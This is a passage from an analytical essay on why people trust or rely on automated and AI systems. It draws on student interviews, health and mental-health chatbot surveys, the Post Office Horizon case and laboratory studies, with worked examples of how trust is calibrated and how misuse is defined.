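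Pal and colleagues attribute the use of AI to its social advantages, including constant access and anonymity. On the alternatives view, these two advantages are quite different. P8 has no teaching assistant to ask at 2 AM. P2 and P6 could ask one in working hours, but they would feel embarrassed or like a nuisance. An all-night help desk should therefore change P8's behaviour but might do nothing for P6. Letting students ask teaching assistants questions anonymously should help P6, but it would be useless to P8 if nobody answered before morning.

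Even P8 could presumably have opened a textbook, searched the web or asked somebody the next day. The paper does not report when the work was due, so it is unclear whether waiting was acceptable.

The interviews provide all three kinds of information, but all of it is self-reported. The researchers kept no record of how often the students consulted AI or teaching assistants, or whether they acted on the answers. Choosing the better of two explanations in an interview is also a different decision from choosing whom to ask for help. The students volunteered through class forums and referrals, so they may have been unusually interested in AI. The paper also doesn't report how many of the eight described each pattern.

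A student who thinks AI is terrible at mathematics may still trust it for definitions and use it mostly for those. A student could also trust a teaching assistant more than AI without distrusting AI, for example by rating the assistant at 9 and AI at 7.

Pal and colleagues describe trust and reliance as "systematically" dissociated and suggest that the two may operate independently. Eight interviews cannot establish how trust and reliance are related among students in general. But some of the interviewees describe their own behaviour in the way the alternatives view predicts, and P8's account in particular is worth testing in a larger study that records actual use.

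### Health questions and access to a doctor

Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a survey of more than 5,500 American adults, conducted by the polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health between 27 October and 22 December 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% said they used it because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, 16% because they could not reach a provider, and 59% to do their own research before seeing a doctor.

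The survey also asked respondents how much they "trust or distrust the accuracy" of health information and advice from AI tools or chatbots, with five answers from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust" (West Health-Gallup, *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*). Among recent users, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither.

About a third of recent users (34%) distrusted the accuracy of AI they had used within the month. This is good evidence that people *use* AI they distrust, but the published figures don't show how many of these users were also among the 16% who could not reach a provider. The overlap could include all of that 16% or none of it. If distrust and lack of access were unrelated, about 5% of recent users would be in both groups (0.34 × 0.16).

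It is also unclear how many of the distrustful users relied on what they read. Fourteen percent of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider, which is clearly reliance, but all of them could belong to the 33% who trusted it. Raynes and Maese point out that only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and suggest that many Americans are making decisions without full confidence in it. That is probably true, but people without full confidence include the 29% who somewhat trusted it.

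KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Of the 458 who had used AI for health advice in the past year, 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These figures agree well with Gallup's, given the margin of error of 6 percentage points for these users.

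In KFF's survey, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else. Gallup found trust among only 33% of recent users, but much of the difference probably comes from the wording, because Gallup offered a neutral answer and a third of its recent users chose it. The shares without trust were similar, as 34% of Gallup's recent users distrusted AI and about 31% of KFF's users did not report at least a fair amount of trust.

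KFF's figures for physical health can be combined to show how trust relates to use in the same people. Since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health, 1,000 adults would divide roughly as follows.

| | Trust AI a great deal or a fair amount | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for physical health in the past year | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Did not | 128 | 582 | 710 |

In KFF's survey, about 61% of the people who trusted AI had used it, compared with 13% of those who did not. The correlation between trust and use is about .49, well above the average of .15 that Patton found in experiments. However, the experiments recorded how people used a system already in front of them, while KFF asked whether people had used AI at all. Use may also have raised trust, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using AI. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for the trust view outside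 the laboratory.

The same table contains evidence against the strong form of that view. About 9% of American adults used AI for physical health without much trust in it. KFF reported their trust and their reasons for using it separately, so we can't tell how many of them lacked a doctor and how many were just curious.

#### Low cost, long waits and convenience

Surveys ask about access in different ways, and the wording greatly affects the answers. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults for its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). It asked 1,919 chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots for each of eight "health and medical reasons". Forty-three percent said they used them to get health information "at little to no cost", and 35% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about.

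Britain's National Health Service (NHS) doesn't charge patients to see a family doctor, so money should matter less there and waiting more. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 2,093 adults between 24 and 30 March 2026. In it, 866 people who had used chatbots for health were asked for their "top three reasons" for doing so. A quarter chose "I was waiting too long for NHS services", and 11% chose the cost of private care.

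| Survey | People asked about reasons | Cost | Access | Speed or convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese, late 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | Could not pay for a visit: 14% | Could not reach a provider: 16% | |
| KFF, early 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | Could not afford a provider: 19% | No provider or appointment: 18% | Wanted quick information or support: 65% |
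| King's College London, March 2026 | Had used chatbots for health | Private care too expensive: 11% | Waiting too long for the NHS: 25% | More convenient or easier to access: 46% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Use chatbots for any purpose | Information at little or no cost: 43% | | Wanted information quickly: 55% |

*KFF's figures are for major reasons. The King's College London figures are for a person's top three reasons.*

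Pew's 43% is more than twice the share who could not afford care in either of the other American surveys, although Pew also counted chatbot users who never ask about health. This is probably because even a person with good insurance can agree that free information is attractive. Pew's figure is therefore weak evidence that people lacked alternatives. Pew also asked how helpful the information was, but a person can find an answer helpful and still doubt it.

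Speed is the most common reason in both American surveys that asked about it, and convenience narrowly leads in the British one. None of these surveys distinguishes people who have no other way to get a quick answer, like the student at 2 AM, from those who have an appointment within days but don't want to wait. The British figure for waiting may also be too low, because respondents could choose only three reasons and some may have had waiting as a fourth.

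The strongest evidence that lack of access matters comes from surveys that compare groups with different options. Among recent users, 32% of those in households earning under $24,000 a year told Gallup that they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said that having no provider or appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. However, both surveys relied on people's own accounts of their motives, and both comparisons included only people who already used AI.

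If missing alternatives drive many people to AI, those who lack a doctor should be more likely to use it. KFF's results on health insurance allow a rough check. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% versus 14%), but KFF found no difference for physical health. Age may explain part of the mental health gap, because younger adults are more often uninsured and more likely to ask AI about their mental health. Insurance is also an imperfect measure of access, because an insured person may wait months for an appointment.

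King's College London also asked about trust, but in a different setting, where people compared doctors with AI in clinical tasks. For psychological therapy, 78% trusted a doctor more and 5% trusted AI more. The 15% of adults who had asked a chatbot instead of contacting the NHS may have trusted a doctor more but still trusted the chatbot enough to use it, so the comparison does not establish that they were using something they distrusted.

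One result from the same survey does fit the idea that people judge a system against what they would otherwise get. The share of respondents who trusted a doctor to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke fell from 58% to 45% when the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long, busy shift.

### Mental health support

Lack of access should matter especially in mental health, where waits are often long and therapy can be expensive. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, from the charity Mental Health UK, describes a late 2025 survey in which 24% of users gave long waiting times as a reason for using chatbots and 41% gave ease of access. King's College London found almost the same figure for waiting times in health in general.

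Another charity distinguishes preference from lack of access more directly. In the survey for Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year had done so instead of seeking formal support, such as a family doctor or talking therapy. Of that 60%, 31% said they preferred AI and 18% said they could not get formal support. About 19% of all these chatbot users therefore used AI because they preferred it (0.60 × 0.31), and about 11% because they could not get formal support (0.60 × 0.18). Another 11% of the 60% said the formal support on offer did not meet their needs, so they perhaps had no useful alternative to AI.

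Of these surveys, only *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes towards AI and towards professionals in detail. It surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from an online panel between 24 and 27 October 2025. When asked "on how many days" in a typical week they used AI tools or chatbots to deal with mental health concerns, 35% said at least one. Respondents also rated seeking help from a professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful. Half the respondents imagined having a mental health concern, and the other half suicidal thoughts.

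Ueda and colleagues found little sign that the people who used AI most thought poorly of it. Respondents on the whole rated professionals more favourably than AI, but the 99 heavy users rated the two almost equally. If people mostly relied on AI for lack of anything better, we might expect heavy users to prefer professionals too. They may have come to like AI by using it, or used it because they already liked it.

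Need also seems to affect whether people rely on AI. People with signs of moderate to severe depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, after adjusting for income, age and other characteristics. People in distress have more to gain from any help, so they may be more willing to try a source they doubt. This fits the decision rule even if they have other options.

The study asked about current and past contact with professionals, which is a weak guide to people's options. Someone who has never seen a therapist may be unable to afford one or may never have wanted one. Among 511 people who had seen a professional and used AI, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since starting to use AI. Some may have cut back because AI was enough for them, and others because they lost their insurance.

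Many people who use chatbots for mental health support have also had professional treatment. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 349 Belgian users, including 73 psychology students. More than half of the students were in psychological treatment or had been. Their most common reason for using a chatbot was that it was always available (63%), followed by finding it easier to talk to than a real person (47%). Only a few wrote that they lacked alternatives. The importance of constant availability could reflect convenience or a gap in access, since a student in weekly therapy may have nobody to call between sessions.

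Ten of the 73 students found the chatbot unhelpful. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited only people who had used it for mental health, but most of the students rarely did so. A student who tried it twice and thought it useless would count as a user, but she would hardly have relied on it.

### Required use and falling trust at work

Rising use and falling trust among workers do not prove that workers rely on AI they distrust, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Suppose that in one year 50% of programmers use an AI assistant and 20% distrust it, and that two years later 60% use it and 40% distrust it. The 40% who then distrust it could be exactly the 40% who don't use it, and trust may have fallen only among people who had already decided against the assistant.

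The totals prove an overlap only when they add up to more than 100%. If 80% of programmers used the assistant and 45% distrusted it, at least 25% did both. Even then, the overlap may include programmers who tried the assistant once last month, or who distrust it with security and rely on it only to write comments. To learn why programmers use an assistant they distrust, researchers would have to ask them whether they could do their work in the time allowed without it.

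An employer can remove that choice by requiring employees to use the assistant. Records of use then show mainly that employees followed the instruction. A programmer could open the assistant every morning to satisfy her manager, then delete what it wrote and do the work herself, using it without relying on it. Her colleague might have so many tasks that he could finish them only by accepting its code. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to know what each did with the assistant's output as well as how often they opened it.

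### The Post Office Horizon case

In the British Post Office scandal, people had to accept the output of a system as well as operate it. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who were self-employed and worked under contract to the Post Office, ran many of these branches. They recorded their transactions in Horizon and regularly had to check the branch's cash and stock against its figures. If the branch had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office held them responsible for the difference.

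In 2019, the High Court in London ruled that defects in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. By then, courts had convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that depended on Horizon's figures.

Many sub-postmasters who suspected the software was at fault called a helpline. They could also pay the shortfall from their own money, sign accounts they believed to be wrong, or give up the branch, which for many meant losing their income and the savings they had put into it. They could not run the branch on a different accounting system or have the Post Office accept their own paper records in place of Horizon's.

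Sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon and kept working meet most of the test for relying on a system they distrusted. They certainly used it, and their contract limited their options. Nobody measured their trust with a questionnaire, but their reports that the software was showing losses that had not occurred are fairly clear evidence of distrust. Those who paid the shortfalls also acted on figures they did not believe. Some sub-postmasters do not fit the test because they thought they had made the mistakes themselves.

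The surveys of chatbot users do not show whether the same people distrust chatbots, rely on them and lack access to other help. Horizon is evidence about compulsion, because a sub-postmaster had to use it to keep her branch. Her continued use shows how much she stood to lose by leaving. A patient who distrusts a chatbot and has no doctor can still stop using it and do nothing. Of the people described here, the student at 2 AM comes closest to having that kind of choice, but the evidence for her case is a few sentences from an interview.

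## Whether experience corrects low initial trust

Sub-postmasters learned about Horizon's faults because they had to use it every day, but someone who is free to refuse a system may never learn that it works. Researchers have given two accounts of whether low initial trust lasts. In the first, propensity to trust matters only while a system is unfamiliar, and is then replaced by trust learned from experience with that particular system. In the second, low trust persists because people who do not rely on a system get little evidence that could change their minds.

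### From propensity to learned trust

A first answer, from 1998 work on trust between people by McKnight, Cummings and Chervany, cited by Lee and See, is that experience can replace general expectations as the basis for trust. A new employee may judge her manager by what she expects of managers, but after a year she has seen that manager keep or break dozens of promises.

Hoff and Bashir similarly distinguish learned trust in machines from dispositional trust, according to *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*.

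Two experiments described earlier fit this answer. Merritt and Ilgen's luggage screeners gave trust ratings before and after using an aid, and the two ratings related differently to other variables. In the other experiment, people had a human and an automated adviser, and their liking for each predicted their reliance only in the first half of the task. But participants in both experiments had the system in front of them for a whole session, whereas a wary person at home can close a program after one try or never open it.

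Lee and See also say that people's propensity to trust influences how they interpret new information, as well as how much they trust at the start. If two people watch a luggage-screening program miss a knife, one might blame the cluttered bag and the other the program. The same experience could then widen the difference in their trust.

### The feedback loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. What people believe about a system affects their trust, trust affects whether they rely on it, and relying on it lets them observe how it performs, which changes what they believe. People who distrust a system probably won't use it, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust is unlikely to grow.

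High trust can also be self-sustaining. People watch automation less closely when they trust it, so they may miss occasional faults and keep trusting it. If a system is right 90% of the time but a trusting user notices only half of its errors, it will seem to her to be right 95% of the time.

Because of this loop, a small initial difference can have a large effect. Lee and See describe two operators whose predisposition to trust differs slightly, just enough that one switches the automation on and the other works by hand. The first sees it work and trusts it much more, while the second's trust may decline. Lee and See suggest that this could explain why some people end up with fully automatic control and others with fully manual control. It is another possible reason most operators of the simulated milk plant kept to one mode.

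### A worked example

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time. She knows her own accuracy but not the system's, and she relies on the system only if she expects it to be right more often than she is. Her belief about the system takes the form of an imagined record of past results. A record of 8 successes in 10 means she expects it to be right 80% of the time, and she adds each new result she sees to the record.

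| Starting belief | What she does and sees | Belief afterwards | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 (80%) | Relies on the system and sees 9 successes in 10 | 17 of 20 (85%) | Keeps relying on it |
| 7 of 10 (70%) | Works alone and sees no results | 7 of 10 (70%) | Keeps working alone |
| 7 of 10 (70%) | Works alone but sees 9 successes in 10 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Starts relying on it |
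| 70 of 100 (70%) | Works alone but sees 9 successes in 10 | 79 of 110 (72%) | Keeps working alone |

The first two people differ by only one imagined success, but one ends up relying on a system that is better than she is, while the other never relies on it.

Two people can both expect the system to be right 70% of the time while one holds that belief ten times as firmly, starting at 70 of 100 rather than 7 of 10. If the system is then right 90% of the time, the firmer believer's estimate after *n* results is (70 + 0.9*n*) ÷ (100 + *n*). She needs about 34 results for her estimate to exceed 75%, while the other person needs about four.

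A person can also end up refusing a good system through bad luck, without having been especially wary of it. If the system makes a mistake the first time the 8-of-10 person uses it, her estimate falls to 8 of 11, or 73%, and she stops. If it is right once and then wrong, her estimate is 9 of 12, exactly 75%, and she no longer expects it to do better than she would. Over a long series of uses, she has about a 26% chance of stopping in this way at some point, and if she sees no results after stopping, she never returns. For someone who starts at 80 of 100, the chance of stopping is below 1 in 10,000.

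The example treats successes and errors alike, but Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. If the person counts each error three times, ten typical results from the 90% system count as 9 successes and 3 failures, or 75% accuracy. This is the same as her own accuracy, so no amount of typical experience would persuade her to use the system.

Real people may also give old results less weight than recent ones. In a time-series analysis that Lee and See describe, a fault affected trust most right after it happened, and the effect then faded exponentially. Someone who weighted results this way would get over a bad first impression sooner than someone who counted every result equally. But she would still need new results, and she gets none if she works without the automation.

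A person can break the loop by trying the system as a test. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves. By her own estimate, the 7-of-10 person would lose an average of only half a right answer by relying on the system ten times (10 × 0.05). Her belief also implies about a 25% chance that the test would raise her estimate of the system above 75%. She should therefore expect the test to make up for that loss if she will face the task about 30 more times. On these figures, refusing to try the system is reasonable if she does the task once a year, but a mistake if she does it every day.

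### What people can see without relying

The strength of the loop depends on the kind of automation. Lee and See use a classification by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in which automation gathers information, analyses it, selects a decision or carries out an action. People can see how well some of these kinds work without relying on them. An operator who doesn't rely on a display that highlights possible targets still sees its suggestions and can compare them with what she finds herself. But someone running a pump by hand can't see how well its automatic controller would do. This may be one reason why trust did not fully recover after the automation improved in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment.

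People can see what a system recommends without learning whether it is right. A driver who ignores her navigation app can still read its instructions, but she does not find out whether its route would have been faster. A luggage screener who disagrees with an aid learns whether the aid was right only if somebody opens the bag.

Other people can supply some of the missing evidence. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller on warnings. False alarms tend to slow people's responses, but hearsay that understated how often they occurred counteracted the delay. Hearsay can therefore also lead people to trust a system more than they should.

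Evidence does not always persuade people. Students rejected the better soldier-spotting program, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned away from an algorithm they had watched beat a human. The feedback loop cannot explain either case, because it depends on people not seeing such evidence, and both groups had seen it.

### Automation that improves with use

Lee and See describe a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which low initial reliability kept trust and reliance lower than they would otherwise have been, even after the system improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined.

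Later experiments changed reliability more gradually. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes a 300-trial experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues. The automation improved from 50% to 100% reliable for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for another. Trust fell in both groups, even though the first group performed better as the automation improved.

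A person who counted every trial equally would have responded differently. The aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points after every 50 trials, so her estimate of it would have risen from 50% after the first 50 trials to 75% after all 300, still far below the 100% the aid had reached by then.

Rittenberg and colleagues then gave a new group an aid that began by being right 70% of the time. The group's trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off. This suggests that early performance can determine whether later improvement raises trust. Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for the reliability below which trust drops sharply, and conclude that the level depends heavily on the system and the setting, so this result doesn't establish 70% as a general threshold.

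Holland and colleagues repeated the comparison between an improving and a declining aid, this time measuring reliance directly. They analysed data from 80 people recruited online, who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Reliance was the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves.

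Trust did not change detectably in either group, but reliance followed the aid's performance. It rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials in the improving group and fell by about 3 in the declining group. Neither trend was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was (p < .001). Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance can change independently of trust.

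People may rely more on a more accurate aid even if they haven't learned how good it is. Suppose participants' first answers are right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch 60% of the time if their first answer is wrong, because they feel unsure, and 40% of the time if it is right. With an aid that is right half the time, their first answer is wrong in 30% of disagreements, so they switch in 46% of them. With a perfect aid, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 60%. Reliance rises by 14 percentage points, although nobody has changed their opinion of the aid or their way of deciding.

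Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge how they were doing. The colours were so evenly balanced that a person who disagreed with the aid could rarely tell which of them was right. These experiments therefore show how people respond when they see a lot of advice but seldom learn whether it was correct. They are less informative about weather forecasts or translation programs, where people often find out whether the output was right.

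Low trust after a bad start also differs from a low propensity to trust machines in general. People who began with an aid that was 50% reliable had good reason to think poorly of it, and their later low trust was partly learned. The experiments suggest that experience does not quickly bring trust into line with performance, but they do not show that a general wariness of machines persists after people use a good one.

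### Who adjusts their trust

Experience would be most useful for correcting low trust if wary people learned from it at least as fast as others. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes substantially with a system's capability, while other people's hardly changes. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, Pop and colleagues asked whether people who expect automation to be trustworthy are better at adjusting their trust. They had 225 people search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an aid whose reliability varied.

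People with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to both increases and decreases in its reliability. Pop's 2013 thesis of the same title describes the same task with 176 participants. The two samples may overlap, so the studies are best treated as one piece of evidence.

This result suggests that trusting people are not merely credulous, because they lowered their trust more than the others did after the aid got worse. In terms of the worked example, they behaved like someone whose favourable belief is easily changed, at 8 of 10 rather than 80 of 100. The less trusting people behaved more like people with firm beliefs, which would make experience slowest to correct low trust in the least trusting people.

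Trust can be sensitive to changes in an aid's reliability and still be inaccurate. Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 70%. One person's trust falls from 100 to 80 on a 100-point scale, and another's falls from 80 to 75. The first person matched the change exactly but still overrates the aid by 10 points, twice as much as the second, who barely adjusted. People who tend to use the full range of a rating scale could also appear more sensitive than they are.

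The difference disappeared when Pop and colleagues manipulated what participants believed caused the aid's errors. They conclude that blaming errors on something outside the automation helps people understand when it is more or less reliable. A screener who thinks an aid misses weapons in crowded bags can trust it with other bags, while one who thinks it is simply faulty has no reason to distinguish between bags. The effect of disposition on learning therefore seems to depend on what people think causes the errors, and giving them an explanation can change that. The study measured trust and perceived reliability, so it does not show whether people also changed how much they used the aid.

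A smaller study seems to support the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993), 24 people without pilot training tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight task while automation monitored the aircraft's systems. Participants also had to catch the malfunctions the automation missed. They completed a scale of "complacency potential", whose questions, despite its name, are mostly about opinions of automation. One item, quoted in *Lessons Lost*, is about saving time by using cash machines.

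According to Lee and See, people who scored high on this scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. If favourable opinions of automation made people careless, the high scorers should have detected fewer. Lee and See call the result unexpected and compare it with findings that trusting people judge others' trustworthiness well. They suggest that trusting people may be better at telling when automation is capable.

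The paper's abstract suggests the opposite. Among the high scorers, Singh and colleagues found that people with higher complacency scores tended to detect a smaller share of failures (a correlation of −.42). They describe a modest link between complacency potential and poor monitoring. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) summarises the study in the same way.

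Both results could be true if high scorers as a group detected more failures than low scorers, but the highest scorers detected fewer than the rest of their group. However, 24 people are too few to establish this pattern. If half of them were high scorers, a correlation of −.42 among them would be compatible with a true value from about −.80 to .20. The study is a reason to doubt that trusting people always monitor badly, but it is weak evidence that they monitor better.

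The study's clearest result is that participants detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Prinzel describes a closely related experiment by the same researchers, in which the automation dealt with either 56% or 88% of malfunctions throughout, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. People monitored poorly at both constant levels. Steady performance may therefore lead people to stop looking, even when the system often fails, and so miss the evidence that should lower their trust.

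### Required use

Requiring people to use a system would break the loop if they refused it only for lack of evidence. In the worked example, ten required uses with nine successes and one error would bring the 7-of-10 person to 16 of 20, or 80%, and she would then keep using the system by choice. But she might resent the requirement and judge the system's mistakes more harshly. If she counted the one error three times, she would be at 16 of 22, or 73%, and would stop as soon as she could.

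Some workplace evidence suggests that exposure raises trust. Lee and See describe Zuboff's field studies of operators adapting to computerised manufacturing. Operators who had worked with computer systems before trusted and accepted the automation more. Their trust rested first on trial and error, then on an understanding of how the technology worked, and finally on faith in it. Such workers usually have limited say over what their employer installs, so this is some sign that using automation can build trust even when people have little choice about it. However, workers who disliked computers may have left or avoided those jobs, which would produce the same difference without anyone changing their mind.

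Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect of requiring manual work rather than automation. As Lee and See describe the experiment, participants monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. In one condition, the system handed the monitoring back to them for ten minutes. Afterwards, they detected substantially more of the automation's failures than people who had kept the automation throughout. These participants were already relying on the automation, so the result doesn't show whether a short period of required automation would help people who refuse it. Resentment could matter more in that case.

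None of these studies compared people who had to use a system with people who were free to refuse it. To separate the effect of evidence from resentment at being forced to use a system, researchers could require one group to use a good system for 50 trials and have a second group work by hand while seeing the same 50 results. Both groups would then choose whether to use the system. If the first group used it less, lack of evidence could not be the reason, because both groups had seen the same results.

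Long-established systems would be a good place to look for slower effects. *Understanding Is Key*, a case study of automated control on British railways, notes that almost all the experiments linking trust to use took place in laboratories. Participants in such experiments typically use a system for an hour or two, whereas the railway system has been running for several decades. Staff who distrusted it at first would have had years to see it succeed or fail. But years of use can correct people's trust only if they can tell the system's mistakes from their own, and some sub-postmasters blamed themselves for errors made by the Horizon accounting software.

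## Whether relying on a poor system is a mistake when nothing better exists, and what would help

Some people have learned from experience that a system is poor but have nothing better to use. Whether they are making a mistake by relying on it depends on which researchers' definition of misuse is applied. The answer affects what would help them, because people who are making a mistake may need better information, but those choosing sensibly among bad options need better options.

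### Two standards for misuse

Suppose the driver with the bad navigation app comes to a junction where only one of three streets leads to her appointment. The app picks the right street 60% of the time. She doesn't know the area and would guess right one time in three, so she follows the app.

Dzindolet and colleagues judge reliance against the person's other options, so by their definition the driver who follows the app is not misusing it. Ignoring the app would cut the driver's chance of taking the right street from 60% to 33%.

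In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) judge reliance only against the system's abilities. They consider trust well calibrated when reliance matches those abilities and miscalibrated when it exceeds them. The driver follows every instruction from an app that is wrong four times in ten, so she seems to rely on it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues would first set aside other influences on her reliance, such as time pressure, so they might excuse her, though a strict version of their standard would not.

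Lee and See also use the system's capabilities as their standard, but they apply it to trust as an attitude, and the driver trusts the app only as much as its capabilities warrant. She fails the standard only when someone applies it to her use of the app.

Applying it to behaviour causes a problem, because a system's accuracy does not by itself determine how much reliance it warrants. Suppose a navigation app is right 60% of the time, and a driver without it can only guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. She does best by always following the app. If she followed it only 60% of the time, to match its accuracy, and guessed at the other junctions, she would take the right street only about 49% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.33). But if she could find her own way 75% of the time, she would do best by never following the app.

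It seems best to judge the system by what it can do and the person by what else she could have done. A defender of the capability standard could object that comparing a system with the available alternatives is too lenient on bad systems. An app that is wrong four times in ten is untrustworthy, however lost its users are, but people can say so without blaming the driver for relying on it.

A fair test of the driver's decision compares the results she could reasonably expect from the options she could reasonably know about. If the app sends her down the wrong street, ignoring it would have turned out better, but she could not have known that at the junction. Nor could she have used a taxi rank around the corner that she had never heard of.

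In the soldier-spotting experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse differently, as the chance that a participant erred when the program erred. Suppose a student would be right 75% of the time alone, and she accepts every answer from a program that is right 90% of the time. She errs every time the program does, so she gets the highest possible score for misuse. Yet unless she can tell which of the program's answers are wrong, accepting them all is better than relying on her own judgment.

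### When the person has evidence against the system

Jovchevski and colleagues write mainly about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. They distinguish two forms. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, people don't check evidence they could easily have checked. In the strong form, people know of the evidence but follow the system anyway, deferring to it as if it had more authority than they do.

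Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could get with reasonable effort. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be biased, but a pilot without such evidence is not. The driver also has a low opinion of the app but no evidence against this particular instruction. She would show the strong form if she passed a sign pointing to her destination and still turned the other way.

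This makes them more lenient towards people without alternatives than their capability standard suggests. They say that deferring to a system can be rational, especially when it reliably outperforms people on tasks people cannot check. They don't settle what someone should do with a poor system she cannot check, but their definition of bias does not cover her case.

Jovchevski and colleagues are stricter with people who doubt their own judgement. In one of their examples, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. They say that if the decision proves wrong, we can call it biased, and that his low confidence doesn't excuse him. In their view, a person's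 self-confidence can cause overtrust but isn't part of its definition.

They are right that low confidence is a weak excuse, since people's confidence in themselves is often a poor guide to their accuracy. But the system's weakness with applicants like this one doesn't show that officers judge them any better. If officers do, he should have kept to his own view, but if they judge them even worse than the system does, deferring was sensible despite the gap in its data.

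The same difficulty affects some of their evidence. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 worse estimates, about 7% of the total, as overtrust.

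But people who defer for good reasons will also sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that when an expert and an AI system disagree, the system is right 60 times in 100 and the expert 40 times. An expert who always defers will correct 60 wrong answers and spoil 40 right ones, for a net gain of 20. To judge whether the pathologists deferred too much, we have to count both kinds of change. They spoiled 38 right answers and corrected 29 wrong ones, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

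An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides clearer evidence of a mistake. Participants in a cooperation game first judged how likely another player was to cooperate, based on that player's earlier choices. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Those who followed the AI advice set aside relevant evidence of their own, so the lack of an alternative cannot explain their reliance.

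### When someone else removed the alternative

If a person relies on a poor system because somebody took away her other options, the fault may lie with whoever took them away. This is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, which is automating a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Suppose a clinic replaces its night nurse with a chatbot that gives poor advice. A patient who follows the advice at midnight may be doing the best she can, but the clinic's managers could have kept the nurse or tested the chatbot first.

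An organisation can also leave an alternative in place but make it too risky to use. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. American doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from drugs such as opioids. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licences.

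Professional pressure to follow a tool can make reliance sensible for the user and bad for others. Suppose a doctor expects to be right 80% of the time by herself and 70% of the time if she follows the tool, and that a right decision is worth 100 to her patient and a wrong one nothing. Using her own judgement is then worth 10 more to each patient on average. If departing from the tool carries a professional risk that she values at 15 on the same scale, she has a selfish reason to follow it. Whether this is misuse depends on whose gains and losses count. A doctor shouldn't put her own risk ahead of her patients' interests, but a hospital that wants her to use her judgement should also stop punishing her for departing from the tool.

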